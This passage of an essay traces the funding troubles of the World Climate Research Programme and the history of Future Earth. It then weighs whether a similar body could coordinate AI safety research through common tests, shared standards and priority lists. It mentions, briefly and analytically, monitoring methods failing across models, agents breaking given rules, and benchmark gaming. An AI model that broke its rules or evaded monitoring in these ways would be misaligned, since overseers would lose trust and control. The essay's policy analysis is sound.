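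The finance group started from 40,000 francs for each core project and 15,000 for each Lighthouse Activity, then made small adjustments for events such as APARC's general assembly. Volunteers can easily accept an almost equal division, but it lets the group avoid deciding which work matters most. The leaders of Safe Landing Climates had two assessments to finish and had asked for 75,000 francs, but the activity received 15,000, the same as Digital Earths. Separate money for tipping points made up some of the difference.

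According to WCRP's record of the May 2025 meeting, participants disagreed about how widely to spread the budget. Jan Polcher, a co-chair of GEWEX, said that the number of budget lines had doubled in six to eight years, which could make the money less effective. Keith Alverson, who ran CliC's project office, agreed that the budget was spread too thin. Pascale Braconnot, a JSC member, worried that a shorter list of budget lines would overlook valuable work. Fanny Adloff, from the ESMO office, said that even a small grant can bring scientists from the Global South to a meeting.

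Adloff's argument is a good reason to protect small travel grants but a weaker reason to keep a separate budget for every activity, since the committee could pay for travel from one shared fund.

The committee also lacked an accurate figure for spending so far in 2025, because the WMO's new finance system was not fully running. The forecasts put the reserve at about 700,000 francs at the end of both 2025 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to withdraw 163,000 francs during 2026.

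### What happened to the money

By April 2026 the WCRP was close to the worst case, as it had lost the US grant and the WMO had reduced its contribution. The WMO was itself short of money and had been cutting staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*.

The two losses were probably connected, because the United States was also behind on its payments to the WMO. Both of the WCRP's main sources of income depended partly on American decisions.

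The reserve filled the gap in 2026, and the JSC left that year's budget unchanged. Its cautious planning had spared the activities another round of mid-year cuts, but had also meant holding the JSC's own 2026 session online and ending nearly all travel by the secretariat. Several participants have said that online meetings are less effective, which is a real loss for a programme that works largely through meetings.

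The programme can draw less from its reserve in 2027. At the open session in April 2026, some participants complained that the JSC's budget looked too large compared with the core projects' allocations. The final decisions were scheduled for closed sessions on 5 and 7 May (WCRP, 2026). By then the secretariat had found that the reserve held about 260,000 francs more than its cautious estimate, and New Zealand had offered additional funding. The committee revised the 2027 budget, increasing the money for core activities.

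That correction to the reserve equalled about two-thirds of the worst-case income for 2026. The WCRP's published decisions do not include a total for the revised 2027 budget, so potential donors cannot see how large the remaining gap is. Participants had suggested defining a minimum operating budget, which would be a sensible figure to publish first.

### Foundations and the finance sector

The WCRP is now looking for money beyond its usual supporters. It has approached governments and research institutes and held early talks with the Wellcome Trust, a large British research foundation. In April 2026 the JSC decided to form a fundraising task team. By September, the WCRP was appealing on its website to companies, governments and foundations for money or in-kind support.

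Daniel Kull, who directs development partnerships at the WMO, told the committee that major foundations can provide substantial sums but usually want an established relationship first, and that international climate funds require accreditation and a lot of administration. The WMO was managing 59 projects worth about 135 million francs, so donors clearly will pay for work on weather and climate. The WCRP has to persuade them to pay for meetings and planning, which is harder.

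Banks and insurers have a more direct interest. Kevin Bourne, a finance specialist advising the programme, said that investors already use climate projections to estimate risks and set prices. But a firm can use CMIP's free data without contributing. Bourne and Naish favoured a club of sponsors, which might help because each firm could see that its competitors were paying too. The secretariat has also considered a "Climate Champions" scheme to recognise major donors, and its pitch to the finance sector concentrates on CMIP and CORDEX.

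Private funding could give donors influence over the research. WCRP uses the IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest, which covers any interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The JSC is preparing rules that will require steering group members to declare such conflicts.

Before an activity approaches a company or foundation for money, its leaders must consult the secretariat, send the JSC a one-page summary and wait for the WMO to assess the risk to its reputation. These rules apply even if the money goes through another institution. Many scientists found the procedure too burdensome, and the secretariat agreed to look for a simpler one, at least for small sums.

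Checking a sponsor's reputation does not guard against every kind of influence, since a respectable insurer could pass and still prefer research on the risks it insures. Some participants suggested using private money for particular purposes such as events. Shared software for CMIP would be another fairly safe choice, because every user benefits and a sponsor could do little to affect the results.

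### How funding agencies first worked together

By 1999 the International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research (IGFA) included agencies and ministries from 21 countries and the European Union. IGFA's *National Updates* (1999) calls the group informal. Its members discussed their budgets and brought the funders' point of view into the planning of international research.

They also tried to find out how much they were spending. Each country listed its projects, and the international offices checked which ones belonged to the programmes' core research. IGFA admitted that this would take a major effort and encouraged members that hosted the offices to offer modest extra funding for the work. It was difficult to agree on what to count, which is another reason to treat the $2,114 million total cautiously.

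In 2000 the group asked its members how they supported international coordination. IGFA (2000) calls this support "glue money", and it was the kind of spending the WCRP most needed. A national agency could easily justify a grant to its own scientists, but no agency was particularly responsible for an office abroad that served everyone.

IGFA also helped to commission the *WCRP Review 2009* (ICSU and IGFA, 2009), which describes IGFA as a forum where agencies could develop strategies together. IGFA had no common research budget, so members had to find the money for any strategy they liked in their own countries.

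### Joint calls through the Belmont Forum

IGFA's successor, the Belmont Forum, goes a step further by organising joint calls for proposals. It also helped to found Future Earth. In a typical joint call, each agency pays only the scientists it would normally support:

1. Interested agencies agree on a topic, and each decides how much to offer and what its money can cover.
2. They publish one call, and scientists from several of the participating countries form a team and submit a single proposal.
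3. An international panel assesses and ranks the proposals.
4. The agencies work out which of the best proposals they can afford together.
5. Each agency makes a separate grant to the team members from its own country.

Under this arrangement, no government has to send research money to another. A team also does not have to win several unrelated funding competitions, where losing any one could end the project.

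The fourth step is difficult because, as with the Joint Climate Research Fund, the partner with the least money can limit what the others can fund. Suppose the French and German agencies can each support six teams, while the Brazilian agency can support two. If the three best proposals all include Brazilian scientists, the third cannot go ahead as planned, even though France and Germany have money left. The agencies can ask Brazil for more money, shrink the project or choose a lower-ranked team.

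### Whether funders or scientists set the agenda

A joint call gives funders more direct influence over research than the WCRP has. Scientists who want the money have to address the chosen topic and find foreign partners. The WCRP can ask for the same things when it endorses a project, but the team must still look for funding.

Slingo and colleagues wanted someone from the WCRP to deal with the Belmont Forum at a high level, and advised the programme to work with others to influence how the forum spent its money. They worried that funders might move money away from fundamental climate science. Their advice implies that the WCRP could not count on funders to adopt its priorities.

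Funding agencies can hold a joint call only on a topic that several of them already want to support, and the grants eventually end. The WCRP can keep a group of specialists working together for much longer, as it has with CMIP. A joint call could help modelling centres study a particular question together, but it would be a poor substitute for the permanent budgets they need to take part in CMIP.

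## The sister programmes that merged into Future Earth

The WCRP deals only with the physical climate. Three other programmes developed alongside it to coordinate research on ecosystems, society and biodiversity, and they also relied on outside funding. In the 2010s their sponsors merged them into a new body called Future Earth. The WCRP stayed separate, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

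### Three neighbouring programmes

ICSU, one of the WCRP's sponsors, founded the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP) in 1987. The programme studied the biology and chemistry of the Earth system, including how forests and plankton take carbon from the air, and closed at the end of 2015. Its best-known contribution is the idea of the Anthropocene, a geological epoch in which people are a main influence on the planet. The chemist Paul Crutzen proposed it at an IGBP meeting in Mexico in 2000. Geologists declined in 2024 to make it a formal epoch, but the word is now widely used outside geology.

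The International Human Dimensions Programme (IHDP) ran from 1990 to 2014, initially under the International Social Science Council, with ICSU as a joint sponsor from 1996. It examined how people cause environmental change and respond to it. One of its projects spent about a decade on institutions, meaning the laws, treaties and customs that govern the use of nature. IHDP reported that the project's main findings appeared as a book in 2008. One conclusion was that no single form of environmental governance is best everywhere, because a rule that protects one ecosystem can fail in another.

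UNESCO and two scientific bodies set up DIVERSITAS in 1991 to study biodiversity, and ICSU joined them later. Its scientists helped make the case for IPBES, a panel that assesses biodiversity research for governments, much as the IPCC does for climate. Governments established IPBES in 2012, two years before DIVERSITAS closed.

The four programmes' subjects overlapped. To predict how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air, for example, scientists need to know how plants respond to heat and drought and how people will use the land. Slingo and colleagues report that the WCRP worked closely with the IGBP to add such processes to climate models, despite tensions between the two programmes.

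### The Earth System Science Partnership

In 2001 the four programmes formed the Earth System Science Partnership (ESSP). The ESSP ran joint projects on carbon, food, water and health, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) page *The Earth System Science Partnership*.

ICSU and the funding agencies' group IGFA reviewed the partnership in 2007. SCOR's *Relations with Non-Governmental Organizations* (2008), a set of reports to an international ocean research committee, summarises the results. The reviewers thought the subject deserved a strong partnership, but they found its staffing and funding "too weak" for it to lead, and too many people had never heard of it or considered it marginal. Each of the four programmes already had its own committee, sponsors and budget, so they had little reason to give up staff or money to a fifth body.

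The Earth System Science Partnership claimed in its slides that almost half of the contributors to the IPCC's fourth assessment were "associated" with the four programmes. That may be true, but those scientists would have been just as closely associated with their own programmes without the partnership.

The joint projects did better than the organisation above them. The Global Carbon Project, which publishes a yearly account of the world's carbon emissions and where they go, is still running, and the WCRP still co-sponsors it. It had a clear product that no single programme could easily have produced.

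The 2007 reviewers wanted to strengthen the partnership, and the ESSP wrote a new strategy in response, but ICSU chose a merger instead. According to Raivio (2016), in *Coordinated global change research*, ICSU did so because an expert review had found gaps and overlaps among the four programmes. The review also found that they were not dealing strategically with society's urgent problems, and concluded that the ESSP "had failed".

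### How funders and science councils designed Future Earth

Future Earth grew out of an ICSU exercise on the future of Earth system research and talks among the Belmont Forum's funding agencies about priorities. Funders therefore helped design the new body from the beginning, whereas in GARP a small group of scientists drew up the plan and then looked for governments to pay for it. The organisers announced Future Earth in 2012, at a conference in London and again at the UN's Rio+20 summit.

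According to Lahsen's *Towards a sustainable Future Earth*, the alliance behind Future Earth included the Belmont Forum, ICSU, the International Social Science Council, three UN bodies (among them UNESCO) and, later, the WMO. The alliance wanted a single structure that would gradually replace the existing programmes, including the WCRP. The WCRP's three sponsors, ICSU, the WMO and the IOC (which is part of UNESCO), thus all had some connection with a plan to replace it.

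SCNAT's *Future Earth Initial Design Report published* describes three research themes: how the planet is changing, global development, and how societies can become sustainable. Future Earth's main promise was "co-design", in which researchers choose their questions together with the people who will use the answers. In a study of drought, for instance, farmers and water managers would help plan the research as well as receive the results.

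The WCRP took part in the early planning. In January 2013, the chairs and directors of all four programmes met in London to discuss how to move the ESSP into Future Earth, according to WCRP's *GEC Directors guiding Future Earth implementation*. Future Earth's *Final report of the Transition Team published* (2013) gives the end of 2014 as the expected date for the new body to be fully running. IR3S, an institute at the University of Tokyo, dates full operation to 2015, with a secretariat split among offices ("hubs") in five countries.

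The old secretariats closed, but some of their people moved to Future Earth. The director of DIVERSITAS took over its Montreal hub (Future Earth, 2015). Most of the research projects moved too. The Earth System Governance project, which IHDP had added in 2008, was on Future Earth's membership list in 2021, as were IGBP's projects on past climates and atmospheric chemistry. Future Earth then had 19 such projects and eight newer "Knowledge-Action Networks" on subjects such as health, cities and the ocean, according to its *Assembly meeting 2021* (2021).

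### Why the WCRP stayed out

Slingo and colleagues give two reasons for the WCRP's decision. Climate scientists valued their growing links with weather research and the rest of the WMO, which Future Earth could not offer. There was also concern that the WCRP would get lost in such a broad agenda, and that pressure for practical applications would dilute its fundamental science. Money probably mattered as well, though the review does not mention it in this context. The WMO paid for most of the WCRP's secretariat, so the programme could refuse to merge and still keep its staff.

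The leaders of ICSU and Future Earth told the review panel that they regretted the decision. They thought it had wasted a chance to bring research communities together and had led to duplication and competition for money. Future Earth's network on oceans, for example, made little sense without CLIVAR, the WCRP's ocean project. CLIVAR did take part, but working out the institutional arrangements took up time.

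The panel largely agreed with them about the science. It saw "no logical scientific argument" for separating the physical climate from the rest of the Earth system, since nobody can work out how the carbon cycle will respond to warming without understanding the water cycle. It had also heard that the split had fragmented the scientists who build Earth system models. The panel criticised the WCRP for joining Future Earth's work on oceans, cities and disasters rather late. The WCRP's own committee learned of the talks on cities only after they had taken place. One of the seven panel members, Fumiko Kasuga, also directed Future Earth's hub in Japan, which may have influenced these criticisms.

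The panel wanted joint projects and a much stronger relationship, but it did not recommend a merger. In the same review, it insisted that the WCRP should keep its focus on physical climate science. These positions are compatible because two organisations can study connected subjects, such as carbon and water, together if they agree on a particular experiment, as they have in the Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project.

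Although Raivio sat on one of Future Earth's committees, he offers some support for the WCRP's choice. He concluded that there was still room for good research within a single discipline and that co-design was not relevant in every situation. Users have little to contribute, for example, to the question of how quickly moist air mixes above the trade-wind ocean.

The WCRP's leaders told the 2018 panel that working with Future Earth had been difficult because it was so new, and that closer ties should wait until it was better established. The panel thought that waiting would leave the WCRP out of new projects. Both positions were reasonable, but Future Earth took much longer to become established than either side seems to have expected.

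### Repeated changes of governance

Future Earth started with a Governing Council and two advisory committees, one for science and one for relations with users. A single advisory committee later replaced the two. In 2016 Raivio wrote that Future Earth was "still struggling" to organise itself and raise funds.

External reviewers completed a mid-term evaluation in 2020. According to Future Earth, they recommended more influence for the research community, more scientists in the governing bodies and a more efficient secretariat with enough authority to do its job. Heide Hackmann, who ran the International Science Council, told the first meeting of Future Earth's new assembly in 2021 that a lot of time and energy had gone into questions of mandate and structure, and spoke of "persistent and powerful divergences" over the organisation's basic purpose. The council was one of Future Earth's backers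 and Hackmann was there to congratulate it, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

The reform abolished the advisory committee and gave the assembly of 139 members the power to elect a council of 17. The research networks had 52 seats in the assembly but only three on the council. The hubs' funders and boards had 14 seats in the assembly and five on the council. Maria Uhle, who co-chaired both the council and the Belmont Forum, said the council needed funders to carry out its decisions and noted that most of its members were scientists. By contrast, funders are mostly absent from the WCRP's committee.

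At the same meeting, the secretariat acknowledged that natural scientists still dominated the community, despite the promise to involve society, and that Future Earth had no national committee in Latin America. Cornelia Krug, who had led the team that planned the reform, wanted the assembly to spend less time on procedure and more on science.

The reviewers' advice on the secretariat took longest to carry out. Future Earth planned to open a central coordination office, with an executive director, by mid-2021. By September 2021 it had approved eight regional hubs but had found no host for the central office, and the hub directors were sharing the executive director's work. Future Earth (2026) announced the office in May 2026, nearly five years late. A climate institute in Hamburg and Arizona State University host it jointly. Wendy Broadgate, who directs the Swedish hub, became interim executive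 director, and Future Earth advertised for a permanent director in July.

### Future Earth in 2025 and 2026

idw's *Future Earth launches Global Coordination Hub* (2026) lists nine regional hubs, in Africa, Canada, China, France, Japan, South Asia, Sweden, Taipei and the United States. Each has to find its own money from ministries, research agencies or foundations. Quebec's research fund, for example, has supported the Montreal hub since 2015, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age, the group that hosts it.

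The 2021 reform also created a common fund. Each hub would pay in a fixed amount every year, and the fund was supposed to give every research network a basic grant. In September 2021, however, the secretariat could not tell the networks how much support they would get in 2022.

Future Earth has so many separate funders that it is hard to work out how much it costs or whether its income is growing. The arrangement offers some protection, because losing one funder would close a hub but leave the others running. The WCRP had no such protection when it lost its US grant. But funders can also push the hubs towards different priorities, and the new executive director will have to coordinate offices that get most of their money from outside the centre.

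Blake (2026), in *Future Earth Releases 10 Year Impact Report*, counts more than 30,000 scientists, 25 research networks and 6,700 publications over the decade. That is fewer than one publication per four scientists in ten years, so either many of the scientists must be only loosely connected with Future Earth, or the count must leave out most of their work. Blake also highlights a paper in *Nature* that proposed safe and just limits for human pressure on the Earth system. The report is Future Earth's account of its own achievements, so it carries less weight than an external review would.

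Future Earth also works with WCRP on a yearly report for policymakers. *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2025/2026* (Future Earth, The Earth League and WCRP, 2025) reviews important research published between January 2024 and June 2025, and a peer-reviewed article accompanies it. In May 2025, WCRP decided to "re-engage" with the report for its 2026 edition, but said that anything beyond supplying expert authors would depend on whether its secretariat had time. It allowed its logo on the 2025 edition only after checks by its chair and the head of its secretariat. WCRP also has an observer seat on Future Earth's council.

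### The merged body and the separate one

The WCRP has had more continuity at the top than Future Earth. It still has the same three sponsors and refers to the same agreement as in 1993, while Future Earth has reorganised its governance twice since 2015 and spent years without a central office. The difference is much smaller among the research projects. The past climates project and the Global Carbon Project survived the closure of the bodies that created them, just as the WCRP's core projects survived a proposal to abolish them. Scientists in both organisations seem more attached to their own projects than to the bodies that oversee them.

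Future Earth has also outlasted its original plan. IR3S wrote that it would run for ten years from 2015, and Raivio considered setting an end date one of the main lessons ICSU had learned from the older programmes. In 2026, Future Earth was opening an office and recruiting a director.

Neither Future Earth nor the WCRP has secure funding. Slingo and colleagues heard that funding agencies had begun to focus more on Future Earth than on the WCRP, but by 2026 both were looking for new donors. The merger therefore does not seem to have solved the problem that weakened the ESSP. It is impossible to say which body is better off without comparable accounts.

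The outputs of the WCRP and Future Earth are difficult to compare because the programmes have different aims. The WCRP has produced CMIP and the 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, which other scientists use routinely. Future Earth's most comparable product, the yearly carbon budget, comes from a project that began under the ESSP. A fairer test of Future Earth would be whether co-design has changed what governments, farmers or companies do, which counts of members and papers don't measure.

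Even a clear difference between the WCRP and Future Earth would be weak evidence about mergers. The WCRP already had the WMO's backing, so it might well have been more stable whatever the other programmes did. Future Earth had to combine more disciplines and build a new secretariat. The WCRP's scientists and connection to the WMO might have made the merged body stronger, but the WCRP did not join.

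## Whether a similar body could steer AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Researchers measure what the systems can do, look for ways to make them behave as intended, and develop methods for monitoring and stopping them.

Some people in the field want an international body to organise AI safety research, and they often cite climate science as a precedent, usually meaning the IPCC. The WCRP is a better guide to influencing which research gets done, since it has tried to do that with very little money. Like climate research, AI safety research has no central funder. But private companies do much of the work, and they compete far more directly than climate modelling centres do.

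### Three jobs that proposals often combine

An assessment body such as the IPCC reviews published research and mainly needs experts' time. A coordinating body such as the WCRP tries to influence future research, so it needs researchers to change their plans. A joint laboratory has its own staff and equipment, which governments have to fund for decades. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) reports that the science behind CERN's proposed next collider is settled but the funding is not.

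Proposals for AI often conflate these jobs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that countries regularly update their AI safety standards and recognise each other's rules. It cites the IPCC as the relevant experience, although the IPCC sets no standards. It also proposes an international scale for classifying AI risks, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) scale for nuclear accidents.

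A body is harder to start if it has several jobs. A government willing to send experts to review published papers may refuse to share computers or admit inspectors, and combining all of these in one proposal gives it a reason to reject them all.

### What already exists

Of the roles such a body could play, assessing evidence has the most support. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. For that edition, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, while more than 100 experts kept full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). IPCC authors have less freedom, because governments must approve their summaries. The AI report makes no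 specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

The UN has since created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and will report every year, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United Nations (2026) published the panel's preliminary report on 1 July and expects a comprehensive one in 2027. A third international assessment would add little to the two already under way.

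Coordination is less developed. The nearest equivalent to the WCRP is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* dates the new name to a meeting in San Diego, after which Britain became the network's coordinator. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

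Members have run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, AI systems that can plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out, on subjects including fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The United States is not among the listed participants in either of these two tests, but it is still active in the network. Its institute, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

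In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for organisations that test models independently. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the guidance covers how to choose a test, keep the settings and scoring comparable, and make sure that a model performs as well as it can.

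Singapore organises a separate attempt to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They started from existing lists by companies, academics and government institutes, and revised the result over several rounds of comments. A second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adds "societal resilience", which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent.

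The Singapore document lists several priorities under each of seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. Few safety researchers would find their own subject missing, and this breadth is a weakness, as it was for the WCRP's Grand Challenges. Casper and his co-authors hope that their list will inform research funding, but it comes with no money.

Grant programmes have a more direct influence. AISI publishes a list of research problems for its funding programme, the Alignment Project, and explains why each one matters. One is how to reward an AI system correctly for work that people cannot easily judge. Applicants have to address a problem on the list, so it probably affects research plans more than a consensus document does, but the list belongs to one country's institute.

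Most parts of a coordinating body therefore already exist, but in different places. The network can organise common tests but has no Chinese member. Singapore can bring American and Chinese scientists together, though so far those scientists have produced documents and no experiments.

### Who has proposed an international body

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists proposals for international AI institutions, including those by Cihon et al. (2020), Ho et al. (2023), Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), de Castris and Thomas (2024), Klein and Patrick (2024), and Wasil, Barnett et al. (2024). Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed such proposals. The precedents for the listed proposals include the IPCC, CERN, civil aviation, financial standards and arms control, but not the WCRP. Several authors would combine features from more than one precedent.

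Other authors have focused on a joint laboratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Elliot Jones on a "CERN for AI". It also cites proposals for joint projects from Miotti and Wasil, and from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager. A laboratory could do research that companies neglect. But it would need a lot of computing power to study the most capable systems, and its members would have to agree on who could use the results.

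*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the assessment job to NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, and adapt the IPCC's procedures. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI and liked how the IPCC draws on models developed by separate groups. However, they thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates of climate risk, and they expected AI developers to press for cautious estimates too.

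*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses a role closer to the WCRP's. It suggests that countries could cooperate on AI safety research much as scientists did before the climate agreements, but warns that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied organisations and has more immediate effects on competition.

### What coordination could add

The best argument for a coordinating body is that it could establish common tests. Casper and colleagues note that a model's score can change substantially with the tools, memory and instructions the evaluator provides. If one company let its model try each task ten times and another allowed a single attempt, it would be hard to tell from their scores which model is more dangerous. Climate modellers had much the same problem before they agreed on common experiments. If AI evaluators used the same tasks, settings and scoring, researchers could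 attribute more of the difference in scores to the models themselves.

A common test can also expose weaknesses that several models share. If a method of monitoring agents fails on systems from six developers, the method is probably at fault. A company that tests only its own model cannot easily learn this.

Shared standards would help even people who never take part in a joint test. An academic could combine results from several laboratories if those laboratories all recorded the model version, the number of attempts and the scoring rules in the same way. The network's guidance is a start, but like CMIP's file conventions, it will matter most if journals and institutes expect people to follow it.

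An agreed list of questions also has some value, especially for a young researcher or a small funding agency without in-house experts. It would have to be much shorter than Singapore's, because a funder cannot treat dozens of subjects as urgent.

None of this has to cost much. According to Casper and colleagues, AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. A body that cost ten times as much as the WCRP's activities would still be a very small part of that. Companies and governments would still have to spend their own money on the tests, as they do with climate simulations.

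Rival states could also work together in such a body. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab sat on Singapore's steering committee in 2026 with Americans from Berkeley and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper and colleagues argue that competitors can share some safety research without giving up much, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The two sides showed at the Singapore conference that they will discuss priorities together. Sharing test results is a bigger step, and they may not take it.

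### Companies control the models

Public institutions own most climate models and have good reasons to publish the results. In AI, a few companies own the most capable models and the computers that run them, and hold most of the data on how people use them. These companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, so a committee of outside scientists could easily end up coordinating research on outdated models.

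Outsiders depend only partly on the companies. Evaluators can pay to use many released models, as other customers do, or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. University groups could therefore run a common test on fairly strong systems even if every leading company refused to help.

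Some companies allow much deeper access. METR, which studies the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, spent part of 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The investigators call their access "unprecedented" in a passage of their findings quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They saw training measurements and test scores for internal models, and interviewed staff. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face.

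These cases show that companies will sometimes give access to people they trust. They are weaker evidence that a company would admit a committee with members from rival companies and countries. A coordinating body would probably have to rely on independent evaluators for work inside the companies and run its own common tests on released models.

### A field that changes in months

An AI test that took five years to prepare, as CMIP6 did, would be useless. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers keep introducing new benchmarks (standard tests), only for developers to game them or for models to reach nearly perfect scores.

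The institutes' network has shown that joint tests can be much quicker, running three in about eight months. Its first written guidance, on the automated testing of language models, took longer and came out around two years after the network began. Members plan to give more attention to agents in later guidance, although companies had already begun to release agents widely in 2025.

A body could deal with some of this by keeping its questions fixed and changing the tasks. "How often does an agent break a rule it has been given?" will still be a sensible question in three years, even if every current task has become too easy. Organisers could use the old and new tasks together for one round, so that a change in the tasks is not mistaken for a change in the models. Satellite operators do something similar when they fly a new satellite alongside the one it will replace.

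Even then, the committee would respond too slowly to new dangers. A company that discovers an unexpected behaviour should not wait for the next international meeting to study it. The body would be more useful for measurements that people need every few months.

### Results that are secret or dangerous to share

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

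METR still disagreed with Anthropic under this arrangement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. An outside reviewer can therefore examine confidential evidence and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

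But other scientists cannot check that conclusion properly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. In climate science, people outside a modelling centre can download the output and try another interpretation. A coordinating body for AI could have one or two other evaluators examine the same private evidence. That would be an improvement, but a poor substitute for an open archive.

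Some results are dangerous to share for reasons unrelated to business. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself help someone make one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that work on such tests could leak information related to national security. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain what they tested and how but withhold dangerous data and methods of defeating safeguards.

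An international body should leave weapons-related tests of AI models to smaller groups of governments that trust each other. Casper and colleagues consider some risk-management standards, risk evaluations and ways of verifying commitments better suited to cooperation between competitors. Leaving out the weapons-related tests would exclude some of the most serious risks from the shared programme, but it would make it much easier for China and the United States to join.

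### Whether researchers agree about useful work

A committee can steer a field only if its members can tell which projects are better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced AI safety researchers agree on the quality of research proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers individually scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

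Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After it, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimate to 77%.

These figures should worry anyone who wants a committee to rank hundreds of proposals. The 77% applies to clear cases that the researchers deliberately chose, and even the rise to 68% came partly from setting aside less confident judgements. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others had more mundane causes, such as someone misreading a proposal.

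A simple calculation suggests that a group could still do better than its members. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently recognises it with probability $p$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If $q$ is 0.53, $p$ is about 0.62. A majority vote among 15 such people would pick the better proposal about 83% of the time.

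This is optimistic because researchers do not make independent mistakes. Many trained in the same places or read the same papers, so fifteen votes may contain much less information than they appear to, as with climate models that share code. The proposals also came from an AI model, and experts might agree more, or less, about work that colleagues had planned in detail.

The results support a modest role for a committee. It could choose a few questions on which members clearly agree after discussion, and leave funders to support competing ideas on the rest. Disagreement also matters less for common tests, because people who disagree about how to make AI safe may still want to know how often an agent ignores its instructions.

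### Competition law

Companies that cooperate on safety also have to comply with competition law. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

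Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to cooperate on a slower pace, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley had told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

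The suit concerns an alleged agreement about pace. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. A common test differs from such an agreement because it does not require anyone to delay a product, and customers benefit if they can compare the results. But the distinction may not reassure company lawyers while the case is undecided, particularly if people from four competitors discuss unreleased models at the same meeting.

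An international body could reduce the risk by dealing with each company separately. Its staff would collect results under written rules, publish the minutes of joint meetings and keep release dates off the agenda. It would then have no say in how fast AI should advance, which some of its supporters would consider the most important question.

### One possible design

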